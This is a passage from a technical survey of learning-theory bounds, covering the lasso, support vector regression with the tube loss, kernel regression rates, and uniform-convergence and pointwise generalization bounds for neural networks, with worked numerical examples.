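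The second inequality holds because Δ·z is at most (λ/2)‖Δ‖₁, and because every non-zero weight outside S adds to the penalty of θ̂ but not to that of θ\*. Since the left-hand side cannot be negative, ‖Δ_N‖₁ is at most 3‖Δ_S‖₁, so the error in the weights of the s relevant features bounds the total error in the weights of the irrelevant ones, however many there are.

Now suppose that the excess risk E is at least κ‖Δ_S‖₂² for some κ > 0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖Δ_S‖₁ is at most √s‖Δ_S‖₂, and so at most √(sE/κ). Hence E ≤ (3λ/2)√(sE/κ), which gives

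E ≤ 9λ²s/(4κ).

With λ of order √((log d)/n), this bound is of order (s log d)/(κn).

The constant κ combines the assumptions that the logistic loss is curved at the relevant scores and that the features are not too strongly correlated. The restricted eigenvalue condition makes the second assumption precise by requiring the mean square of Δ·x over the sample to be at least a fixed positive multiple of ‖Δ_S‖₂² for every Δ with ‖Δ_N‖₁ ≤ 3‖Δ_S‖₁. This restriction on Δ is needed when d exceeds n, because some nonzero Δ then gives Δ·x = 0 on the whole sample.

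The fast bound can require a large sample before it improves on the slow one. Suppose that five of 1,000 features have weight 0.2, and all scores under θ\* and θ̂ lie between −1 and 1. In the best case κ is about 0.098, and with δ = 0.05 the fast bound is about 2,400/n. The slow bound 2λ‖θ\*‖₁, which can use half the λ of the fast bound, is 4.6/√n. The fast bound is smaller only above about 280,000 examples. If the scores ranged from −5 to 5, κ would be about 30 times smaller.

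Kwémou (2012), in *Non-asymptotic Oracle Inequalities for the Lasso and Group Lasso*, proves both a slow and a fast bound for logistic regression with fixed inputs. The slow bound, of order ‖θ‖₁√((log d)/n), needs no assumption about correlations between features. The fast bound also requires the restricted eigenvalue condition and a limit on the scores. Neither requires the true log-odds to be linear in the features. Both bound the risk for new labels at the same inputs, so they don't directly cover new inputs.

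*High-dimensional generalized linear models and the lasso* (van de Geer, 2008) covers random inputs. For Lipschitz losses, including the logistic, the excess risk of the learned function is at most a constant times the smallest sum, over sparse vectors, of the vector's excess risk and (s log d)/n, where s is its number of nonzero entries. The bound requires that the features are bounded relative to their standard deviation, that their correlations are limited, and that the excess risk grows like the squared distance from the best function.

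Van de Geer gives explicit constants, which require λ to be at least 8√(2 log(2d)/n). For d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, this minimum is 0.31. If all features are ±1, a penalty this large sets every weight to zero unless some feature alone predicts the label with more than 81 per cent accuracy. Van de Geer takes the constants as a sign that the theory is informative about finite samples, and recommends choosing λ by cross-validation in practice.

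Alquier, Cottet and Lecué (2019), in *Estimation bounds and sharp oracle inequalities of regularized procedures*, drop the bound on the features but assume that they are independent standard normal variables. They also restrict the weights to a Euclidean ball of fixed radius. If the best vector in this ball is close to one with s non-zero weights, then with λ of order √((log d)/n) the excess risk is at most a constant times the smaller of

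(s log d)/n and ‖θ\*‖₁ √((log d)/n).

For s = 5, ‖θ\*‖₁ = 5, d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, these expressions equal 0.0035 and 0.13. The constant is unspecified, so the numbers show only the possible gain from sparsity. The theorem needs no assumption about the labels, because the curvature of the logistic loss under normal inputs gives the variance condition for fast rates.

Alquier and colleagues also study a penalty called SLOPE, which penalises larger weights at a higher rate than smaller ones. Using it replaces the factor log d with log(ed/s). This makes little difference for very sparse targets, but with 100 relevant features out of 1,000 it reduces the factor from 6.9 to 3.3.

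### More examples than features

Ng's comparison of L1 and L2 penalties matters most when features outnumber examples, but the gap persists with more data. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) proves for the squared loss that, with noise, rotationally invariant learners remain worse than simple alternatives even after seeing d or more examples, although d independent examples would determine a noiseless linear target exactly.

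Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, extend the result to logistic regression. They assume standard normal inputs and labels that follow a logistic model with a sparse weight vector of Euclidean length 1. Once n exceeds a constant multiple of d, every rotationally invariant learner has an expected excess risk of at least order (d − 1)/n. This lower bound applies to L2-penalised logistic regression for every λ, and to gradient descent with early stopping.

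The proof replaces the fixed target with a random one. Rotating the target doesn't change the average risk of an invariant learner, so the learner does no better on the fixed target than on one whose direction is drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. For a random direction, n labels leave an uncertainty of order 1/√n in each of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to the target, and each of these directions contributes order 1/n to the excess risk.

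The gap comes only from the randomness of the labels. If the learner were given the true probabilities instead of labels drawn from them, even plain logistic regression would recover the weights exactly from more than d inputs that span all d dimensions.

Ghosh and colleagues give an upper bound for gradient descent on a model in which each weight is a product of two parameters. Each weight then changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so irrelevant weights that start small stay small if training stops at the right time. The paper describes the excess risk as order (s log d)/n, but its theorem doesn't establish this rate for large n. The theorem bounds the squared distance to the true weights by a term of that order plus two terms that don't shrink as n grows, one of which is about 0.03 for a target of length 1.

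The logistic lasso fills this gap, since the theorem of Alquier and colleagues covers the same inputs and gives a rate of (s log d)/n without that remainder. With five relevant features out of 1,000, s log d is about 35 and d − 1 is 999, so the L1 penalty reduces the excess risk by a factor of almost 30, up to constants.

*Sparse Polyak* (2025) proposes a step-size rule for fitting sparse models, including sparse logistic regression. With this rule, the speed of convergence and the final precision stay constant as d/n grows, as long as the same ratio, (s log d)/n, does too. The paper also criticises an earlier guarantee for requiring every input to have Euclidean length at most 1, which it calls extremely restrictive in high dimensions. For example, an input with 1,000 features, each equal to ±1, has length about 32.

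## Support vector regression

Support vector regression minimises the average tube loss, max(0, |y − f(x)| − τ), plus λ‖f‖² over a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. That space can have infinite dimension, so the guarantees depend on the norm of f rather than on the number of parameters. If the target function lies in the space, a uniform bound over every function the learner could choose gives an excess risk of order n^(−1/3). The absorption argument improves this to n^(−1/2). Smooth kernels allow rates close to 1/n, but for the tube loss the proof needs conditions on the distribution of the labels. All the bounds below assume a kernel with k(x, x) ≤ 1, such as the Gaussian.

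### The tube loss and the size of the solution

Changing a prediction by u changes the absolute residual |y − f(x)| by at most u. Subtracting τ and replacing negative values with zero cannot increase that change, so the tube loss has Lipschitz constant 1 for every τ. *Duality in RKHSs with Infinite Dimensional Outputs* (2019) checks the same property case by case for labels that are vectors or functions. The tube loss is convex but piecewise linear, so it has no curvature.

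Suppose the labels lie in [−1, 1]. The usual comparison with the zero function, whose empirical risk is at most 1 − τ, then gives

‖f̂‖ ≤ √((1 − τ)/λ) ≤ 1/√λ.

This limit on the norm also limits the predictions. In a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, f(x) is the inner product of f with the function k(x, ·), whose norm is √k(x, x), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖√k(x, x) ≤ ‖f‖. For λ = 0.01, predictions therefore lie between −10 and 10, and the loss can be as large as 11 even though no label exceeds 1.

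### A bound from the full ball

A ball of radius r has Rademacher complexity at most r/√n. The tube loss does not increase it, and symmetrisation doubles it, so the expected uniform deviation on the ball is at most 2r/√n in each direction. With r = 1/√λ, this is 2/√(λn). For any fixed f, the expected empirical risk equals the risk, so

E R(f̂) ≤ R(f) + λ‖f‖² + 2/√(λn).

Let R\* be the lowest tube risk of any function. The approximation error function

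A(λ) = min over f of [R(f) + λ‖f‖²] − R\*

measures how well the space can approximate the target at a given price of complexity. Choosing the best f in the bound shows that the expected excess risk over R\* is at most A(λ) + 2/√(λn).

If some f\* in the space attains R\*, then A(λ) ≤ λ‖f\*‖². The bound on the excess risk is then smallest at λ = ‖f\*‖^(−4/3) n^(−1/3), where it equals 3‖f\*‖^(2/3) n^(−1/3). For ‖f\*‖ = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.14.

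### Absorbing the deviation

The full-ball bound uses the largest norm f̂ could have. The absorption argument instead uses a deviation of C‖f‖/√n for each function, which the penalty offsets. Regression requires a small adjustment. The logistic loss of the zero function is always log 2, but its tube loss depends on the label, so its deviation is not zero. Subtracting the zero function's loss from every loss solves this problem and leaves all comparisons between functions unchanged. The losses of f and the zero function differ by at most |f(x)|, and so by at most ‖f‖.

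The result is the oracle inequality for a squared penalty,

R(f̂) ≤ R(f) + 2λ‖f‖² + C²/(2λn).

This example uses n = 10,000, λ = 0.01, a target of norm 1 and C = 2, and omits confidence terms. The deviation on the full ball is C/√(λn) = 0.2. In the oracle inequality, the penalty and the remainder are 0.02 each, which total 0.04. The remainder is half the square of the full-ball deviation, so it is much smaller whenever that deviation is small. With the best λ, this total is 2C‖f\*‖/√n. The full-ball bound would need about 422,000 examples to reach 0.04, even with its own best λ.

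The adjustment also removes the need for bounded labels, because the difference between the two losses is bounded by a quantity that does not depend on y. Alquier and colleagues likewise need no assumption on the labels when the loss is Lipschitz. If the risk is infinite, they compare functions by the expected difference in loss, which is still finite.

*A General Theory of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Wang, 2026) obtains both rates for medical treatment rules fitted by weighted classification with a kernel. For convex Lipschitz losses, the bound contains a term of order 1/(λn) and the rate is n^(−1/2). For bounded nonconvex losses, the term is of order 1/√(λn) and the rate is n^(−1/3). The slower rate comes from the proof, which uses the full ball. Absorption does not require convexity, so it gives n^(−1/2) for nonconvex Lipschitz losses too, provided the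 algorithm finds the global minimum.

### What the tube width changes

The width τ hardly affects the size of these bounds. It does not change the Lipschitz constant or appear in the oracle inequality. In the full-ball bound, setting τ = 0.1 reduces the deviation only from 0.2 to 0.19.

The bounds control the tube risk R, so the width τ affects what they guarantee about the absolute error. The absolute error is at least the tube loss and at most the tube loss plus τ. A guarantee of 0.04 for the tube risk therefore gives a guarantee of 0.04 + τ for the expected absolute error. For τ = 0.1 this is 0.14, and it never falls below 0.1 however large n is. One remedy is to shrink the tube as n grows. Hu and Yao (2017), in *Learning Rates of Regression with q-norm Loss and Threshold*, set τ = n^(−η) for losses that grow like a power of the distance from the tube. The smallest of several exponents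 in their bound, including η, determines the rate, so τ need not shrink faster than the other terms.

A narrow tube makes the solution less sparse. The learned function has the form f̂(x) = Σᵢ βᵢ k(xᵢ, x), and βᵢ is zero for every example strictly inside the tube. The examples with non-zero βᵢ are the support vectors, and the time needed for each prediction is proportional to their number. Steinwart and Christmann show in *Sparsity of SVMs that use the ε-insensitive loss* that, for symmetric noise with a single peak and positive density at τ, the fraction of support vectors approaches the probability that the noise exceeds τ in absolute value. For normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, the limit is 92 per cent at τ = 0.01, 32 per cent at τ = 0.1 and 5 per cent at τ = 0.2. The result requires λ to tend to zero slowly enough that λ²n tends to infinity, so it does not quite cover λ proportional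 to 1/√n.

### When the tube loss finds the median

If the noise is well behaved, τ can stay fixed. Suppose that y = f\*(x) + noise, where the noise is independent of x and has a symmetric density q that never rises away from zero. As the prediction moves away from f\*(x), the expected tube loss at distance t increases at a rate equal to the probability that the noise lies between τ − t and τ + t. For t ≤ τ this probability is at least t·q(τ), so the expected loss rises by at least q(τ)t²/2. A small excess risk then forces f to be close to f\*, which is both the median and the mean of the labels given x:

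E|f(x) − f\*(x)| ≤ √(2[R(f) − R\*]/q(τ)),

provided that the excess risk is small enough. With the same normal noise and an excess risk of 0.004, the limit on the average error is 0.057 at τ = 0.1 and 0.12 at τ = 0.2. The wider tube leaves far fewer support vectors but locates the median less precisely.

The density at the edge of the tube matters because only examples near the edge enter or leave the tube when the prediction changes slightly. Steinwart and Christmann prove in *How SVMs can estimate quantiles and the median* that the median is the only minimiser of the tube risk if the label distributions are symmetric, give no single value positive probability, and have some mass near f\*(x) ± τ. Without mass there, the minimiser need not be unique. For example, if the noise is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability and τ = 0.1, every prediction within 0.4 of f\*(x) has an expected tube loss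 of 0.4, but the expected squared error of these predictions ranges from 0.25 to 0.41.

A bound on the tube risk does not always carry over to other losses. *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024) shows that minimising the tube loss can fail to minimise the squared loss, even when the labels fall outside the tube around the mean with probability bounded away from zero. It obtains positive results for several other losses, including the absolute and Huber losses, when the label distributions are symmetric and bounded.

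### The inequality of Steinwart, Hush and Scovel

Faster rates need more than a Lipschitz constant and a norm. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2006), in *A new concentration result for regularized risk minimizers*, treat convex losses whose size grows at most like |t|^α in the prediction t, with α between 1 and 2. The tube loss has α = 1 and the squared loss has α = 2. The labels lie in [−1, 1], and there are two main assumptions:

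- **Entropy.** The unit ball of the kernel space satisfies log N₂(η) ≤ c η^(−p) on every sample, for some p between 0 and 2.
- **Variance.** For every f with norm at most 1/√λ, the mean square of the difference between the losses of f and f\* is at most a constant times (‖f‖∞ + 1)^v (R(f) − R\*)^ϑ. Here ‖f‖∞ is the largest absolute prediction, v is between 0 and 2, and ϑ is at most 1.

With high probability, the excess risk of f̂ is then less than A(λ) + ε for any ε that is at least A(λ) + λ and at least as large as four terms that depend on n. The main one is

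[K/(λᵘn)]ʷ, with u = (2αp + v(2 − p))/4 and w = 4/(8 − 2αp − (v + 2ϑ)(2 − p)),

where K does not depend on λ or n.

The proof localises twice, in variance and in norm. Let f_λ minimise R(f) + λ‖f‖², and suppose that the penalised risk of f exceeds this minimum by e. Since R(f) is at least R\*,

λ‖f‖² ≤ R(f) − R\* + λ‖f‖² = A(λ) + e.

A nearly optimal function therefore has norm at most √((A(λ) + e)/λ), which can be far below 1/√λ. In the running example, A(λ) is at most 0.01 and the deviation on a ball of radius r is at most 0.02r. If we bound e by this deviation, the norm is at most √(1 + 2r). Starting from r = 10, applying this bound repeatedly reduces the radius to 4.6, 3.2 and 2.7, and eventually to 2.4.

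The proof replaces this iteration with a convexity argument like van de Geer's, along the segment from f_λ to f̂. The argument only has to consider functions whose penalised risk exceeds the minimum by exactly e, and the norm and variance of these functions are both bounded. An earlier method by two of the same authors reached similar rates but required fixing the whole sequence of λ values in advance.

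For least squares with the regression function in the space, the excess risk is of order λ as long as λ^(1+p/2)n tends to infinity. A Sobolev space of order m contains functions on d-dimensional inputs with m square-integrable derivatives, and for this space p = d/m. The excess risk is then of order n^(−2m/(2m+d)) log n, which is optimal up to the logarithm. For m = 4 and d = 2, this rate without the logarithm is n^(−4/5), which is about 0.0006 at n = 10,000, compared with 0.01 for n^(−1/2).

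### Absolute, squared and intermediate losses

Steinwart and colleagues also compare the losses |y − t|^α as ways to estimate the regression function, with the squared error as the measure of success and symmetric label distributions. If λ = n^(−κ) with κ ≤ 2/(2 + p), every α between 1 and 2 gives the same rate, n^(−κ). If λ is smaller than this, the exponent of the rate falls to

2/(2 + p) − (κ − 2/(2 + p)) · 2/(2 − α).

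For p = 1, the best κ is 2/3. At κ = 0.75, the rate is n^(−0.48) for α = 1.1 and n^(−0.33) for α = 1.5, and there is no guarantee for α ≥ 1.75. Steinwart and colleagues suggest that α near 1 may therefore be preferable, since it is less sensitive to a penalty that is too light. But the constants are worse near α = 1. The constant in the variance condition is 8α/(α − 1), which is 16 for the squared loss (α = 2) and 88 for α = 1.1, and grows without bound as α approaches 1. The rates are also only upper bounds, so comparing them does not establish that the squared loss performs worse.

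### What carries over to the tube loss

For the tube loss, the growth condition, the entropy condition and the localisation in norm hold for any distribution of the labels on [−1, 1]. The variance condition holds only in a weak form. Since the loss is Lipschitz, the squared difference between the losses of f and f\* is at most (‖f‖∞ + 1)², which corresponds to v = 2 and ϑ = 0. The main term becomes K/(λn), and the rate is again n^(−1/2).

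The noise model with a symmetric, single-peaked density gives a stronger variance condition. Beyond distance τ, the expected loss rises by at least q(τ)τt/2. Combining this with the quadratic bound for smaller distances gives

E(f − f\*)² ≤ (2/(τq(τ))) (‖f‖∞ + 1) [R(f) − R\*],

for τ ≤ 1. This is the variance condition with v = ϑ = 1. For noise uniform on [−½, ½] and τ = 0.1, the constant is 20. The following table shows the resulting bounds when the target lies in the space, up to constants.

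| Loss | Condition on the labels in [−1, 1] | Excess risk | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | none | λ + 1/(λn) | n^(−1/2) |
| Tube | symmetric, single-peaked noise with q(τ) > 0 | λ + n^(−4/(2+p))/λ | n^(−2/(2+p)) |
| Squared | none | λ, if λ^(1+p/2)n → ∞ | just short of n^(−2/(2+p)) |

Under a suitable noise condition, support vector regression achieves the same rate as least squares, which is n^(−2m/(2m+d)) in a Sobolev space. Least squares does not need this condition because the curvature of the squared loss gives the variance bound.

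### Targets outside the space

A target outside the space has infinite norm, so A(λ) shrinks more slowly than λ. The squared loss has a simple formula. Write the target as Σⱼ cⱼφⱼ, where φⱼ are the kernel's eigenfunctions and μⱼ its eigenvalues. The squared norm is Σⱼ cⱼ²/μⱼ, and minimising over each coefficient separately gives

A(λ) = Σⱼ cⱼ² λ/(μⱼ + λ).

If μⱼ = 4⁻ʲ and cⱼ² = 2⁻ʲ, the norm is infinite, but A(λ) still shrinks roughly like √λ, from 0.207 at λ = 0.01 to 0.022 at λ = 0.0001.

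As before, suppose that A(λ) is at most a constant times λ^β. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, study a loss that for the median is half the absolute error, so it covers the tube loss with τ = 0. They show that β = s/(2m − s) if the space is Sobolev of order m, the target has only s derivatives, with d/2 < s < m, and the input distribution is well spread. The same β works for any τ if the minimiser of the tube risk is that smooth, because a Lipschitz loss gives A(λ) ≤ min over f of [E|f − f\*| + λ‖f‖²].

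Their oracle inequality applies to predictions clipped to [−1, 1] and assumes a variance condition with exponent ϑ. The table below compares its rates with the earlier ones for m = 4 and d = 2. A target with s = 2 has β = 1/3.

| Argument | Target in the space | Target with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ball | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/5) |
| Absorption | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) |
| Clipping, ϑ = 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−2/5) |
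| Clipping, ϑ = 1 | n^(−4/5) | n^(−1/2) |

Clipping helps most when the target is outside the space, because the norm of f̂ then grows as λ shrinks but the clipped predictions do not. If the noise density is also bounded above, the excess risk is at most proportional to E(f − f\*)². This raises β from s/(2m − s) to s/m, or from 1/3 to 1/2, and improves the last rate in the table to n^(−2/3).

These rates require a λ that depends on β, ϑ and the kernel's eigenvalues. Steinwart and Christmann also discuss hold-out selection, which does not require knowing these quantities.

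### Kernel regression results from 2026

The term 1/(λn) is a worst case over all kernels bounded by 1. Kalogridis (2026), in *Generalized nonparametric regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replaces it with a quantity that depends on the kernel. For a broad family of convex losses, the mean squared distance between f̂ and the target is of order

N∞(λ)/n + λ^β,

where N∞(λ), the spectral complexity, is the largest value of ‖f‖∞² among functions with E f² + λ‖f‖² ≤ 1. Such functions have ‖f‖² ≤ 1/λ, so N∞(λ) is at most 1/λ, or 100 for λ = 0.01. If the eigenvalues are 0.4j⁻⁴ and no eigenfunction exceeds √2 in absolute value, N∞(0.01) is at most about 4.6. At this λ, the infinite-dimensional space has roughly the estimation error of a model with five parameters.

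Kalogridis does not require a smooth or globally Lipschitz loss, but does need the average slope of the loss to change linearly near the target. When the loss has corners, this is again a condition on the noise. The proof approximates the objective near f_λ by a linear term and controls the remainder by symmetrisation. The variance term does not depend on whether the target lies in the space. The result is asymptotic, so it does not give a failure probability at a particular n.

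Theory is more advanced for the squared loss. According to *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (2026), analyses that assume only a smoothness condition on the target and a decay rate for the eigenvalues achieve optimal rates for some targets outside the space, but not for the roughest ones. In the Sobolev setting, their condition amounts to s ≥ m − d/2, which excludes the target with s = 2 above. For heavy-tailed noise, some earlier rates depended on how many moments the noise has, but work from 2026 proves that regularised least squares attains the optimal rate.

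The dimension in these rates need not be the number of features. *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning* (2026) analyses empirical risk minimisation over a kernel ball, the constrained form of the problem. For the Gaussian kernel, the excess risk falls at a rate arbitrarily close to 1/n. For the Laplace kernel, whose functions are much rougher, the exponent of 1/n is close to (2 + D)/(2 + 2D), where D is an intrinsic dimension of the set that contains the inputs. That exponent is 0.6 for D = 4 and 0.52 for D = 20. The theorem assumes a variance condition, which the tube loss would again meet only with suitable noise.

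## Penalised neural networks

A neural network applies several linear maps in sequence, with a simple non-linear function between them. Pseudo-dimension and covering numbers give valid bounds for networks, but at practical sizes these bounds are vacuous: they are far above 1, while test and training error differ by only a few percentage points. On some problems, no two-sided uniform deviation bound can explain why a trained network predicts well, even if the class is restricted to functions that training produces. Bounds that assign a separate complexity to each learned function can avoid this obstacle, but values measured in 2026 were still vacuous.

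### Pseudo-dimension and depth

Most of this theory concerns piecewise-linear networks, such as those built from the ReLU function max(0, t). *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension of such networks with W weights in L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. By contrast, the VC dimension of a linear classifier equals its number of weights.

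Nearly the same upper bound holds for the pseudo-dimension as for the VC dimension. If we add the threshold t as an extra input and subtract it from the output f(x), the sign of the new network's output shows whether f(x) > t. The pseudo-dimension is therefore at most the VC dimension of a network with one more input and one more weight, as *A general approximation lower bound in Lᵖ norm* (2022) notes.

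The factor L comes from counting regions of weight space, as in the ElasticNet bound. For m fixed inputs, the values entering layer i are polynomials in the weights of degree at most i, as long as no unit in the earlier layers crosses zero on any input. The signs of these polynomials divide each region into at most about (mW²)^W pieces. Over L layers this gives at most about (mW²)^(WL) regions, so the networks can shatter at most O(WL log W) inputs.

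Depth therefore increases the estimation error. In *Deeper or Wider*, Yang and He (2024) compare networks with the same number of weights, W, trained on n examples under the squared loss without label noise. Up to logarithms, the estimation error is of order W/n for wide networks with few layers and W²/n for narrow, deep ones. With 1,000 weights and 10 million examples, these are 0.0001 and 0.1. However, depth also makes the approximation error fall faster as W grows, doubling the exponent of the rate.

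### Covers from weight norms

Covers can also depend on the size of the weights. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) covers each layer with Maurey's argument and combines the covers by induction. An error in one layer is multiplied by at most the product of the spectral norms of the later layers, where the spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. Suppose that keeping layer k's contribution to the output error below ηₖ requires a metric entropy of bₖ²/ηₖ². Dividing a total error η among the layers so as to minimise the total entropy then gives an entropy of (Σₖ bₖ^(2/3))³/η².

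Up to logarithms, the resulting bound on the deviation is of order

(r/(γ√n)) · Πₖ sₖ · [Σₖ (‖Aₖ − Zₖ‖₂,₁/sₖ)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

Here r is the largest input length, γ the margin between the correct class's score and the next highest, and sₖ the spectral norm of the weight matrix Aₖ. Zₖ is Aₖ before training, and the (2,1) norm is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's columns. The number of weights appears only in the logarithms, but the product of spectral norms can grow exponentially with depth. For example, ten layers, each with spectral norm 2, contribute a factor of 1,024.

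### Parameter symmetries

Different weights can represent the same function. Renumbering the hidden units of a layer leaves the function unchanged, as does multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c. A cover built on a grid of weights therefore counts each function many times.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (November 2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, remove both kinds of duplicate. For a network with S parameters, all between −B and B, they show that the covering number in the largest difference over all inputs is at most

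(C/G) ε^(−(S−H)),

where C depends on the architecture and on B. In a fully connected network, H is the number of hidden units and G is the number of ways to renumber them within their layers. Rescaling each unit moves its parameters onto a face of the cube of allowed values, which removes one dimension per unit. Keeping one grid point from each set of renumbered copies then divides the count by G. A matching lower bound shows that the exponent S − H is the best possible for each fixed architecture.

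A network with one input and 128 hidden units has 385 parameters, so S − H is 257. If inputs and parameters lie in [−1, 1], accounting for the symmetries lowers the bound on the metric entropy at ε = 0.01 from about 5,700 to 3,300. For a loss in [0, 1] with Lipschitz constant 1, it lowers the bound on the expected excess risk from about 3,900/√n to 3,000/√n. The number of examples needed to guarantee an expected excess risk of at most 0.1 then falls from 1.5 billion to 880 million.

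The reduction is much smaller for large networks. In a deep network of constant width 1,000, rescaling reduces the exponent by only about 0.1 per cent. Deng and colleagues describe both reductions as lower-order corrections in wide networks. The rate in n does not change.

### The case against uniform convergence

The main objection to applying these bounds to deep learning has three premises:

1. Networks can fit random labels, so the uniform deviation over everything an architecture can represent is large.
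2. On some problems, the uniform deviation stays large even over only those functions that training produces.
3. The standard capacity bounds are upper bounds on this uniform deviation.

It follows that, on those problems, the standard bounds cannot explain why the trained network predicts well.

Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors found in 2017 that networks used in practice easily fit random data, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) recounts. For a class that can fit every relabelling of the sample, Koltchinskii's random-sign penalty is about 1, which gives no useful bound on an error rate because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The finding leaves open whether networks trained on real labels lie in a smaller class, such as a norm ball.

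Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, address this possibility with a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. It also has D noise coordinates, which are independent normal variables with variance 32/D. If the weights start at zero, one gradient step on each of the n training examples makes them 2nu on the signal part and, on the noise part, the sum of the examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

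When n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the signal contributes 4 to the score in the correct direction. On a new example, the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 1.0, so the error rate is about 0.004 per cent. On a training example, the noise vector matches its own copy in the weights, which adds about 32. Reversing the noise in every training example changes this contribution to about −32, so the classifier gets all 1,000 reversed examples wrong.

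The reversed sample has the same distribution as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a set of samples of probability δ, but for δ ≤ ¼ at least one remaining sample has a reversal that also remains. The uniform deviation over the learned classifiers is therefore almost 1, although each has risk close to zero.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres of radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell roughly like 1/√n, but when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label, the network misclassified all of them. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both sets perfectly, so the argument no longer applied.

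They also measured norm-based bounds on networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With a batch size of 1, test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least like n^(0.68) because the weight norms increased with the sample size. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

### What the examples rule out

The examples rule out two-sided bounds, which limit |R − R̂| for every learned function on nearly every sample. Bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and covering numbers are two-sided. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the existing PAC-Bayesian bounds for single networks, which start from a prior distribution over functions, also imply two-sided bounds. A bound whose value depends on the function but not on the sample fails too.

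One-sided bounds remain possible. In the linear example, every learned classifier has a very small risk, so R − R̂ is never large. The oracle inequality needs only an upper bound on R − R̂ for the learned function, since Hoeffding's inequality handles the comparison function. But symmetrisation and covers control both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter know of no simple way to make the existing tools one-sided.

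Their results also do not rule out uniform convergence for training with an explicit penalty such as weight decay. They are consistent with the theorem that links learnability to uniform convergence, because that theorem concerns all distributions, while the examples concern one algorithm on one distribution.

### Surrogates

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply the uniform bound to a surrogate q, a simpler predictor related to the learned one:

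R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R(q)] + [R(q) − R̂(q)] + [R̂(q) − R̂(f̂)].

Only the middle term needs uniform convergence. They work this out for linear regression with more features than examples, where f̂ is the smallest-norm function that fits the noisy labels exactly. The risk of f̂ can approach the lowest possible risk, but any class that contains f̂ with probability above two thirds has an expected uniform deviation above 1.5 times that lowest risk for arbitrarily large n. They use the smallest-norm fit to the noiseless labels as a surrogate. The surrogate's uniform deviation tends to zero under the conditions for benign overfitting, and they bound the other two terms directly.

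*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) analyses the sphere example using a closed-form expression for the trained network and describes the work of Negrea and colleagues as the closest to its own.

### Pointwise bounds

Li and Xu (May 2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, assign a complexity to each function. Choose a prior distribution π over functions before seeing the data. The pointwise dimension of f at scale ε is log(1/π(B)), where B is the set of functions within ε of f. For losses in [0, 1], with probability at least 1 − δ, every f satisfies

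R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ C [ε + √(log(1/π(B))/n) + √(log(2 log(2n)/δ)/n)],

where C is an unspecified constant and ε can depend on f. Sutherland's penalty for functions with a binary description has the same form, with a single function in place of the ball B.

The distance between two functions is the average absolute difference between their losses on the sample, plus the expected difference on a new example. Because this distance depends on the sample, the bound can be small in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. Suppose the signal has one coordinate, and let π give probability ½ to each of the two classifiers that use only its sign. The correct one makes no errors, so it lies within 0.00004 of the learned classifier, whose pointwise dimension is then at most log 2. On the reversed sample, the correct and learned classifiers are about 1 apart, and the bound is large, as it must be. However, nobody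 can compute this distance from the sample alone, and calling it small in this example already assumes that the learned classifier has a low risk.

Any complexity d(f) that satisfies such a bound can serve as a penalty. If f̂ minimises R̂(f) + C√((d(f) + log(2/δ))/n), Li and Xu prove that for every f\*

R(f̂) − R(f\*) ≤ (C + √½) √((d(f\*) + log(2/δ))/n).

The proof is the absorption argument from the oracle inequality.

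For networks, the Riemannian dimension is an upper bound on the pointwise dimension. Each layer contributes the sum of its input and output widths, multiplied by the number of directions in which its incoming features vary appreciably and by a logarithmic factor. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. If its incoming features vary appreciably in only 12 directions, it contributes about 98,000 times the logarithmic factor.

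### Measured values

Li and Xu computed this dimension for fully connected networks on MNIST and for residual networks (ResNets) on the image collection CIFAR-10. The table shows the square root of the ratio of the dimension to the number of training examples, which is 60,000 for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10. It leaves out all constants and the term ε.

| Network | Test minus training error | From VC dimension | From Riemannian dimension |
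|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 0.021 | 124 | 33 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 0.021 | 596 | 28 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.075 | 37 | 13 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.058 | 233 | 7.2 |

All the bounds are vacuous. For the last entry to equal the measured gap, the dimension would have to be about 166 instead of 2.6 million. The Riemannian dimension falls as the networks grow, whereas the VC dimension rises. The error gap also mostly falls on CIFAR-10, but it has no clear trend with width on MNIST.

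The ResNet figures may also be too low. Li and Xu estimated the number of feature directions from random projections to at most an eighth of each layer's dimension. For ResNet-20, their estimate equals this maximum in every layer they list, so the true number could be higher. Computing the bound from the sample requires a condition on the learned features that they leave as an open problem.

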